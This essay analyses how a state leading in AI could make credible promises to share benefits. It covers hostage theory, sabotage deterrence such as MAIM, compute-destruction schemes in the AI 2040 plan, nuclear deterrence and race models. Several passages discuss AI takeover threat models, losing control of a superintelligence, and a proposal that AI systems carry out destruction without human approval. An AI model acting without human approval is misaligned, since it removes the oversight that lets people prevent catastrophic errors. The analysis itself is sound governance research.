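The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why anyone would want to be exposed like this. A company has the right to sue people, and also the "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders couldn't rely on its promises. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would also struggle to make promises that others could rely on.

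### What makes a good hostage

A hostage should be dear to the giver and of little use to the holder, who might otherwise take it without cause. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman used this point to distinguish hostages from collateral in "Contract Law and the State of Nature" (1985), a study of deals that no state enforces. Collateral, such as gold, is worth something to both sides, while a true hostage matters only to the giver. The economist Oliver Williamson gave a brutal example in "Credible Commitments" (1983). A king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her.

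Suppose a rival expects to receive 20 from a sharing deal and holds some of the leader's AI chips, which would be worth 60 to it. The rival does better by taking the chips and giving up the deal. If it could only switch the chips off, it would gain nothing by doing so and would lose the 20.

The rival may still be tempted to misuse its ability to attack. As with a veto, it can use the threat to demand more than it is owed. It may also benefit from the destruction itself if the two are still competing and the loss slows the leader down.

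| What the other side can take or destroy | Could it profit by taking it? | Could a dominant leader replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold in escrow | Yes | Yes, out of its new wealth |
| AI chips that the rival can use | Yes | Yes, probably within months |
| AI chips that the rival can only switch off | Only by slowing the leader down | Yes, probably within months |
| The leader's cities and their people | No | No |

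The last column matters because the holder may overestimate how much the giver cares. David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England granted John Marshal a truce and took John's son William as security. John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. An AI leader with working chip factories could similarly say that it can replace its data centres. The threat also failed because Stephen was too soft-hearted to kill William.

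### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). If one state seems close to building superintelligence that it alone would control, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go on to missile strikes. Each state knows the others would do this, so none makes the attempt.

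Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by pre-emption. Rivals threaten to stop the leader before it has attacked anyone, rather than to take revenge after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. They think the threat is realistic because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. To stay vulnerable, the leader would avoid fortifying its AI projects, and it would build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people.

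Williamson describes commitments as reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, and threats as one-sided attempts to pre-empt an advantage. MAIM is closer to a threat, because a rival can sabotage a data centre without the leader having agreed to anything.

Three RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a leader that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the leader towards less dangerous methods, and that a leader determined to resist would have to spend heavily on protection.

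A sharing deal would give the leader more to lose. Under the earlier offer of a fifth, an honest leader keeps 80. Suppose successful cheating brings the leader 100, but it gets nothing if the rival wrecks its programme. The leader should keep its word as long as sabotage has more than a 20% chance of working. If the rival demanded a complete halt instead, the leader would have nothing to lose by cheating and would try it at almost any odds. But if dominance were worth 400 to the leader, sabotage would have to work at least 80% of the time to deter cheating, even with the deal in place.

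The damage also has to last. A leader that lost 90% of its computing power would return to its old level in a little over eight months if chip deliveries continued, according to the replacement formula used earlier for seized chips. The rival would have to attack again, or attack the chip factories too.

MAIM doesn't cover payments, but it could help with them indirectly, because as long as the leader can't become dominant, it still has to worry about lost trade, lawsuits and frozen assets. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would last for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

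### When should the rival strike?

Threats of this kind are older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for states to be willing to bomb any data centre that broke a ban on frontier AI. It notes that this approach assumes outsiders can recognise dangerous progress and stop it in time.

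In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that rivals can track each other's AI progress. First, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm may matter more. For example, DeepSeek's comparatively cheap R1 model surprised American officials. Second, a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it. Third, the work may be spread over many sites, which makes it harder to monitor. Fourth, spying can itself start a crisis, because a spy sent to measure a rival's progress may also steal its methods.

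False alarms and missed advances would both be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new Chinese model design.

A rival could easily attack an honest leader by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance in any year that the leader is making a bid for dominance. The rival's spies notice 90% of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is only about 32%. The rival in the earlier game would still attack, because it would rather fight a war than accept more than a 20% chance of domination. About two-thirds of its attacks would be on a leader that had done nothing wrong.

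Arnold adds that the leader can foresee this. If it thinks an attack is coming, it has a reason to strike first, and the rival knows that too.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence, which would make states nervous with or without MAIM. They propose one fairly clear red line, a project in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They cite forecasts that such a project would need months or years to reach superintelligence, though another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take days or weeks. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it must be, and no state has yet taken down the American power grid.

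That comparison is weaker than it looks. The threshold for a response may be vague, but everyone would notice a blackout across America, while a dangerous training run might look like any other from outside. Peter Wildeford makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, since a nuclear attack is an obvious red line.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

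*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a joint slowdown, makes vulnerability to attack part of a formal agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and deliberately enter *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes two ways to do this in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American and Chinese chips could each need a regular code from the other country to keep running. The blunter method is to build the data centres where the other side's troops can reach them. The United States would put its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. If Chinese troops arrived, the American staff would presumably destroy the chips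 to stop China from taking them.

Either way, the rival can deprive the leader of the chips but can't easily use them. This makes them a better hostage than chips a neutral host could seize for itself. Kokotajlo prefers remote sites to data centres in Virginia because Chinese missiles landing near Washington could start a world war.

The plan needs the threat because it lets computing power keep growing while it holds back the methods that would use it most dangerously. The risk is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of *g*, the explosion is faster by a factor of

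$$5^{\log_{10} g}$$

In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. A rival that needed a week to confirm a breach and hold a cabinet meeting could be too late.

### Would the rival carry out the threat?

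Forethought mainly worries that the rival would see the breach in time and still do nothing. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to attack first, but the rival would have to attack first to enforce this deal, and the same fear would hold it back. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones.

Suppose the rival counts domination as a loss of 100 and losing its own data centres as a loss of 40. Even if destroying the leader's chips were certain to prevent domination, the rival should do it only if it thought domination was more than 40% likely. As its economy comes to depend more on AI, losing its data centres might count as a loss of 80. The rival would then tolerate a domination risk of up to 80%, so the leader could do more each year without being attacked.

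Forethought thinks an attack would have to be even more destructive. The leader's surviving chip factories and robots could soon rebuild the data centres, so the rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and would lose its own in return. In a rich economy run by AI, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington over export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying them.

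It suggests that reliable AI systems might carry out the destruction without human approval, though a false alarm could then wreck two economies.

Kokotajlo answers that carrying out the threat is supposed to be very damaging. Nobody should destroy an economy over a tariff, so the threat should deter only steps that another great power fears more than losing its own data centres. For anything less, states would use ordinary diplomacy. Kokotajlo concedes that a rival might back down if it thought the leader's new project was probably safe, and that this judgement might be wrong. The world would still have gained several years of slower AI development and much more public knowledge of what the laboratories were doing.

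That is a fair defence of the plan as a way to avoid catastrophe, but it also means the threat can't enforce a sharing deal. A rival that is owed 20 will not give up data centres worth 40 to punish the leader for keeping the money.

Forethought would rather ban new data centres and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms, so that a collapse of the deal would be less explosive. Kokotajlo would be happy with that too, but points out that an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed.

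### Disputes, dependence and hosts

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the plan is only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's chips, but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in. The critique objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for tariffs.

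One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how many rules to include and still thought it had chosen well. They invited the critic to propose a better system, and argued that open research plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if states had to work out everything else as they went. The critic answered that the lack of rules could stop states from signing at all, because a government would see the danger from a future AI as uncertain but the danger of letting its greatest rival shut down its economy as definite.

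The critic has the stronger argument, at least about sharing. A deal about money would produce constant small disputes over late payments, accounting or which income counts. The parties would need proportionate penalties, such as the short power cuts a host country could impose.

The critique also repeats the objection about unclear signals. During the Cold War, radar stations could detect incoming missiles, and each side knew that the other had such stations. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts who are known for disagreeing.

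One side may also depend less on computing power than the other. If destroying everyone's data centres would cost the American economy 50 units and the Chinese economy 20, China might provoke the destruction to gain economically relative to the United States, even if nobody had broken the deal. Forethought's figures suggest that the United States might instead gain an advantage in AI. In its scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, out of the other's reach. If only those survived, the United States would have ten times as much computing power as China instead of less than twice as much. Mutual destruction might therefore improve China's relative economic position but would leave it further behind in AI, and neither government could be sure which the other cared about more.

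The host countries have interests of their own. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman says the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. He also argues that exposed data centres invite seizure and sabotage, and that in a crisis each side would feel pressure to use its chips before it lost them.

Kokotajlo thinks many countries would want to host the data centres because it would give them power over AI. Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might ask for part-ownership of the data centres or the right to see what happens inside them. If Canada refused, the parties could choose somewhere else. But Kokotajlo admits that building there is a huge concession to the host, and that talks over who may destroy what could fail.

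More great powers would make those talks harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's computing power, and Forethought points out that China and Europe could break the deal together.

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates that the agreement in its plan would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% annually, and the cumulative chance would pass 20% in the fourth year.

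### The hostages that already exist

The leader's people are already exposed to attack by any rival whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike. Each side could destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army, so Schelling compared the nuclear balance to the old exchange of hostages, though in this case neither side had to send its people anywhere.

James Fearon, a theorist of costly signals, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a leader could escape vulnerability to attack only through a first strike that reliably destroyed all the rival's weapons or through a nearly perfect defence. He thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

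A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose the rival has 100 weapons and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The leader would have only a 37% chance of destroying all of them. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

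The rival can also make the task harder by building decoys, choosing routes at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put its own in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy ship could hunt them.

A perfect defence would be harder still, because even a shield that stopped every missile would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon asks why a state that can't keep drugs out should expect to keep out small nuclear devices.

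Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think that the only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons so much faster than anyone else that it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies to such claims that a debate which assumes AI can do anything the laws of physics allow can't guide policy, and that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of the weapons.

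Fearon's argument relies on the rival to keep adapting, which is its weakest point when the rival has accepted a sharing deal. The calculation above also assumes that each weapon survives or fails separately. If the leader's AI found one flaw that affected the whole force, such as a fault in its communications, 100 weapons would be no safer than one. A rival that had closed its AI programme would be slower to find and repair that flaw.

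A leader could promise to stay open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited their missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing threats from other states and terrorists. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so the case fits the power-shift problem fairly well. But Russia could still try to keep the United States vulnerable. Fearon notes that American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. A rival can build new weapons to keep the leader's cities within reach, whereas it can't refill an escrow account with the leader's money.

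### Survival and the unpaid fifth

Fearon compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction. The stronger side usually wins a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

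To see what this means for a sharing deal, suppose that a nuclear war would cost either side 1,000. Neither will accept a risk of war that costs it more than it could win:

| What they are fighting over | Value to the leader | Value to the rival | Highest risk the leader accepts | Highest risk the rival accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unpaid fifth | 20 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| The rival's independence | 100 | 800 | 10% | 80% |

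The rival easily wins the auction over its independence. In the dispute over money, the two sides are equal, but the leader already has the money, so the rival would have to make the first threat. The leader could also underpay by a tenth, which would leave the rival fighting over 2 and able to justify at most a 0.2% risk of war.

North Korea again fits the pattern. Its weapons protect its government, but when Kim Jong Un asked President Trump at their 2019 Hanoi summit to lift most of the sanctions, Trump refused and the talks ended early.

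Nuclear weapons would nonetheless make the leader's promise easier to accept. The rival in the opening example refused the offer of a fifth once it saw more than a one in twelve chance that the leader would become dominant and break the deal, mainly because it feared for its survival. Let *e* be the chance that its nuclear forces fail to protect it from such a leader. The rival should accept as long as the chance *q* of dominance and betrayal satisfies

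$$q < \frac{10}{20 + 100e}$$

If the rival's nuclear forces are useless, *e* is 1 and the limit is still one in twelve. If they have a 10% chance of failing, the limit rises to one in three, and if they are certain to work, it rises to one half. The limit rises because the rival would lose less if the leader didn't pay, not because the rival is more confident that the leader will.

Staying open to attack helps only rivals that have nuclear weapons. Germany or Brazil would have to rely on an ally's promise to use its nuclear weapons on their behalf, which may be no more believable than the leader's promise to share. The leader could still exclude a nuclear-armed rival from trade or use AI propaganda to turn its citizens against one another, and perhaps no single step would be serious enough to justify a nuclear threat.

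A nuclear-armed rival that closes its AI laboratories should therefore keep its submarines and insist on the right to modernise them with whatever AI that requires. The leader may accept this more easily than a Chinese off switch for its data centres, because it has already lived with the submarines for decades.

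## How much of its lead should the leader give up?

Submarines can protect a rival's independence, but they can't make the leader share the benefits it promised. A leader with a smaller lead would be easier to hold to its promises. It would gain less from breaking them, because it would be less sure of getting its way afterwards. Other states would also have more to punish it with, such as trade it still needed and AI systems nearly as good as its own.

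The leader could therefore make its promise more believable by giving up part of its lead. But it would also lose other benefits of that lead, so it has to decide how much, if any, to give up.

### A worked example

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A leader is *L* months ahead of its rival. If it breaks its promise it gains 10*L*, and other states can impose a penalty of 90 − 5*L*. As in the earlier game, it keeps its word if the penalty is at least as large as the gain:

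$$90 - 5L \ge 10L$$

The promise therefore holds up to a lead of six months.

| Lead | Gain from a breach | Penalty | Does the promise hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 30 | 75 | Yes |
| 6 months | 60 | 60 | Just |
| 8 months | 80 | 50 | No |
| 9 months | 90 | 45 | No |

A leader that is nine months ahead has to give up three months of its lead. Giving up only one month would be a waste, because with an eight-month lead it would still gain from breaking its promise, and the rival would know that.

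If the penalty starts at *P* and falls by *s* for each month of lead, and each month adds *g* to the gain, the longest lead at which the promise holds is

$$L = \frac{P}{g+s}$$

If progress speeds up until each month of lead matters twice as much, *g* and *s* both double, and the limit drops from six months to three. A promise that was believable last year may then stop being believable, even though the lead hasn't grown in months.

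### When the concession pays

Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of starting a war to stop a leader that is nine months ahead, and a 4% chance if the lead is six months. If the leader would lose 100 in a war, giving up three months reduces its expected loss by 6. An honest leader that values each month of lead at 1.5 would lose only 4.5 by giving them up, so it should do so. The value of 1.5 is much lower than the 10 in the first calculation because an honest leader wants the months for things such as selling products earlier or correcting mistakes, not for dominating anyone.

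Small changes reverse the answer:

| What changes | Saving | Cost | Should the leader concede? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| A month of lead is worth 2.5 | 6 | 7.5 | No |
| The chance of war falls from 5% to 2% | 3 | 4.5 | No |
| War costs 60 | 3.6 | 4.5 | No |
| The leader is 12 months ahead and has to give up six, for the same fall in risk | 6 | 9 | No |

Nobody knows these quantities well enough to say which row applies, so two advisers to the same government could reasonably disagree about the concession.

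A dishonest leader would lose much more by making the concession. With a nine-month lead, it could break its promise for a net gain of 45, but with a six-month lead it would gain nothing. If a war would stop it from becoming dominant, it should make the concession only if it thinks refusing carries more than about a one in three chance of war. The rival can therefore learn something about a leader's aims from its willingness to shorten its lead, but not from a sunk cost.

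### Bargaining over power itself

Most models of war let states bargain over territory or money and take their strength as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state doesn't offer to become less strong. In the basic model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods, and either can fight instead. If one is about to become much stronger, the other may attack at once.

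Chadefaux then also lets them trade the resources that would decide who wins a war in the second period. With this change they never fight, however large or sudden the shift in power would have been. A state that gives up resources today can demand less tomorrow, so the other state doesn't have to trust it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked roughly this way. The United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's. Under the treaty, the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, and the other naval powers accepted limits too. The treaty eased the rivalry with Britain, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later.

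Chadefaux also explains how such bargains can fail, and several of the reasons fit AI:

- A state can't easily give up knowledge or experience. An AI leader can scrap its chips, but its engineers will remember how they trained the last model. Chadefaux considers this a smaller problem than it seems, because such assets usually need material ones to be useful.
- Some capabilities come in one piece, like a first nuclear weapon. If a single training run decides who becomes dominant, any concession may be either too small to reassure the rival or so large that the leader then needs reassurance itself.
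- The same resources may produce both wealth and military power. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to calm its neighbours, and a leader whose economy runs on AI would be just as reluctant.

A leader may also worry about what the rival will ask for next. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide a territory, where each division sets their chances of winning a war in the next round. They stay at peace if small changes in territory change those chances only slightly. A sudden jump in those chances, for example when one side gets across a river, can lead to war.

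Peace may not protect the weaker side, though. Suppose each state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory, and both value the next round at 90% of the current one. If a war would hurt one state as much as losing the whole territory for a round, the other can take 1% of the territory every round, because each loss is just too small to fight over. A state that began with half would have nothing left after 50 rounds.

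The concessions stop near an even split if extra territory has a weaker effect on the odds, but if the effect is stronger, whichever state is clearly ahead ends up with nearly everything. AI could resemble either case. If a few months can decide who dominates, a leader that gave up three months of its lead might soon face a demand for the rest. So fast progress would give the rival more reason to ask for a concession, but it would also give the leader more reason to refuse.

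Openness might reduce the concession the leader needs to make. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that come from a state's own military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows a bid for dominance would provoke an attack and so doesn't make one. This would help an AI leader only if inspectors could recognise a bid for dominance, which is difficult.

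### What models of AI races add

The best-known argument against shortening a lead comes from "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams of differing ability race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of care, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. Let *e* be the enmity between the teams, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's abilities and the best team is ahead by Δ, its level of care is

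$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful than this, the second team would do better to cut corners and overtake it.

In this model, a shorter lead makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is total and a nine-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 10%. If the leader gives up three months, the chance rises to 40%. If the leader would lose 100 in a disaster, this concession adds 30 to its expected losses from disaster but reduces its expected losses from war by only 6.

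But a believable offer to share should also reduce enmity, because losing would be less bad. If *e* fell from 1 to two-thirds, the chance of disaster would go back to 10%. A rival that had stopped racing would put no pressure on the leader to cut corners. The danger is greatest if the leader gives up its lead while the rival is still racing and doesn't yet believe the promise.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, object that the 2016 model leaves out why countries invest in the race. In their own model, two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* from the added risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of still coming first. Both will accelerate,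 whatever they expect the other to do, if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If *c* is larger, restraint can last, provided each country expects it of the other.

Sharing helps by reducing the difference between winning and losing. Suppose the winner gets 100 more than the loser, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 15. The left side is 20, so both countries accelerate. If each promised to hand the loser a fifth of that 100, and each believed the other, the difference would fall to 60 and the left side to 12. Restraint would then be possible but fragile, because each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

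Abraham and colleagues also model countries that invest round by round until AGI arrives. If accelerating would gain a country 5 when AGI arrives but cost it 1 in every round before that, it holds back as long as the chance of AGI in a given round is below one in six. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. The countries in this model start out equal, so it can't be used to work out how many months of its lead a leader should give up.

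*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race in which discoveries come at random and nobody knows which one will turn out to be transformative AI. In the deal it studies, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so its lead stays the same length. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

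When the prize is large, the deal may work only if the lead is neither too short nor too long. In one example, the leader has to be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, because it might win. If it is three or more ahead, the leader stops sharing, because it has little to fear from the laggard. A leader that far ahead could make a deal possible by first giving up part of its lead.

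Stafford and Trager also find cases in which shared knowledge works and money doesn't. When the leader pays in money, its lead keeps growing until it can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. (In other cases only money works.) This is a problem for the worked example, where the leader gives up three months only once. If the rival then closes its laboratories, the lead grows by a month every month, and the leader would have to keep sharing to hold its lead at six months.

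One proposed precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The nuclear powers agreed to offer that help partly because several other states could soon have built a bomb. One historian, Swango, denies that the treaty was based on this exchange, because the United States also helped states outside it.

The deal in the model also ends too early for a rival that wants a share of the final gains. The leader keeps the last discovery for itself, and the laggard suffers a permanent loss from then on. Sharing along the way can make the leader stick to the deal until it becomes dominant, but the model includes no promise about what happens afterwards.

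### Time for safety or a reason to attack

People who want the United States to stay far ahead in AI often value the lead for the time it provides. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country spend some of that time making AI safe when the most dangerous systems arrived. A country that was only weeks ahead could hardly stop to do this without losing its lead.

The AI Futures Project expects whoever wins the race to be only slightly ahead, and not to slow down alone to reduce the risk. It also worries that if the winner succeeds, a tiny group of people might control the world's only army of superintelligent AIs for some months. A shorter lead would give that group fewer months without a competitor.

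*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals should be willing to attack the project before it succeeds. They would hold back only if they didn't know about it, didn't understand its importance, or thought they could still win. A leader can't count on rivals' ignorance, and they would think they could still win only if the race were close. If the project succeeded, the leader might lose control of the AI, or the people who controlled it might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

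There are strong arguments against both a long lead, which gives rivals a reason to attack, and a short one, which encourages the leader to cut corners. Katzke and Futerman would avoid the choice with a verified agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. But their case depends on AI producing a sudden jump in military power. If AI increased military power gradually, rivals would have less reason to attack and more time to catch up.

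The two sides disagree less than they appear to when the leader's rival is still doing research. If a leader that is nine months ahead stops for three months to make its systems safe, its lead falls to six months, which is the concession the rival wanted. The disagreement is mainly about timing. For safety, the leader should save those months until its systems become dangerous, but the rival wants the lead to shrink before closing its own laboratories. Any months the leader gives up early won't be available for safety work later.

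### How long is the lead now?

In September 2026, Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead of China (Volz and Metz, 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*). Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

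Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest American ones in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of software that users see and click on. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

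Part of the disagreement is about which tasks to count. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly behind the best models at cyberattacks. A rival that fears a disabling attack should care more about the cyberattack result than about front-end coding.

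Even on a single index, the same gap can be measured as four months or seven. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by four months, or 8 points on its index. The leading models gain 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at the normal rate. The four-month figure measures how long ago the leading models were as good as the followers are now. The two figures can differ because progress comes in steps. If the leader has just released a much better model, it may be many points ahead but have been so for only a few weeks.

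Percentages are even harder to interpret, because converting them into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October.

A month's lead is also worth more when AI improves faster. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling took eight months, they would be about 60% as long.

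Models are only part of what makes a state powerful. By the May 2025 estimate quoted earlier, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of about 21 months if computing power doubles every nine months. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and doubts that a lead of about eight months in models would bring dominance. American companies may also have better unreleased models, so a suspicious rival will assume a longer lead than public tests indicate.

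This uncertainty is as large as the concession in the worked example. If the leader is really three months ahead and gives up three, it has no lead left. If it is nine months ahead but believes it is six, it will give up nothing and its promise will fail. The two governments would do better to agree on a test and a date than on a number of months.

### Slowing, publishing and handing over chips

| What the leader does | How the lead shrinks | How easily the leader can reverse it |
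| --- | --- | --- |
| Slows its own work | The rival catches up, if it keeps working | It can restart within days |
| Publishes its research | The rival skips work the leader has already done | It can't take back what others have read, but it can stop publishing |
| Hands over chips | The rival trains better models over the following months | It can't easily recover the chips, but it can buy more |

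Slowing down is the simplest choice, and it doesn't give anyone new technology. But the leader keeps its engineers, data and chips, and can speed up again whenever it likes. In July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border to show that France did not intend to attack. General Joffre later reversed the order. Destroying battleships under the 1922 treaty was a much stronger guarantee, because they took years to replace.

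A pause may also shorten the lead less than it seems to. If the leader keeps buying chips at the current rate, it will have about 26% more computing power after three months, which it can use to make up some of the lost time. It can also keep improving its methods through small experiments that outsiders would hardly notice. A pause that also covered chip purchases and research would be harder to undo, but it would be much harder to check. If the rival has already stopped its own research, a pause by the leader doesn't shorten the lead at all.

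Publishing is better at keeping a lead to a fixed length. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If it released everything more than six months old, it could stay about six months ahead in knowledge, even after the rival had closed its laboratories. The rival would have to trust that the leader wasn't leaving out the most important results. The rival would also need engineers and chips to use the research, so it couldn't close down completely. Giving the research only to the rival would reduce the risk of terrorists using it, but research known to two governments and their companies might not stay secret for long.

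Giving away chips would help the rival more than it would set back the leader. By the same May 2025 estimate, a quarter of America's computing power would more than double China's. At the current rate of growth, the leader could replace what it gave in about three months, and the rival would keep what it received. But like other transfers of capability, this would strengthen a state that might still decide to race.

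A leader could combine the methods by publishing research and then pausing while the rival puts it to use. If the leader ended the pause early, the rival would still have the research. The leader should start by publishing a little, because it can always publish more later.
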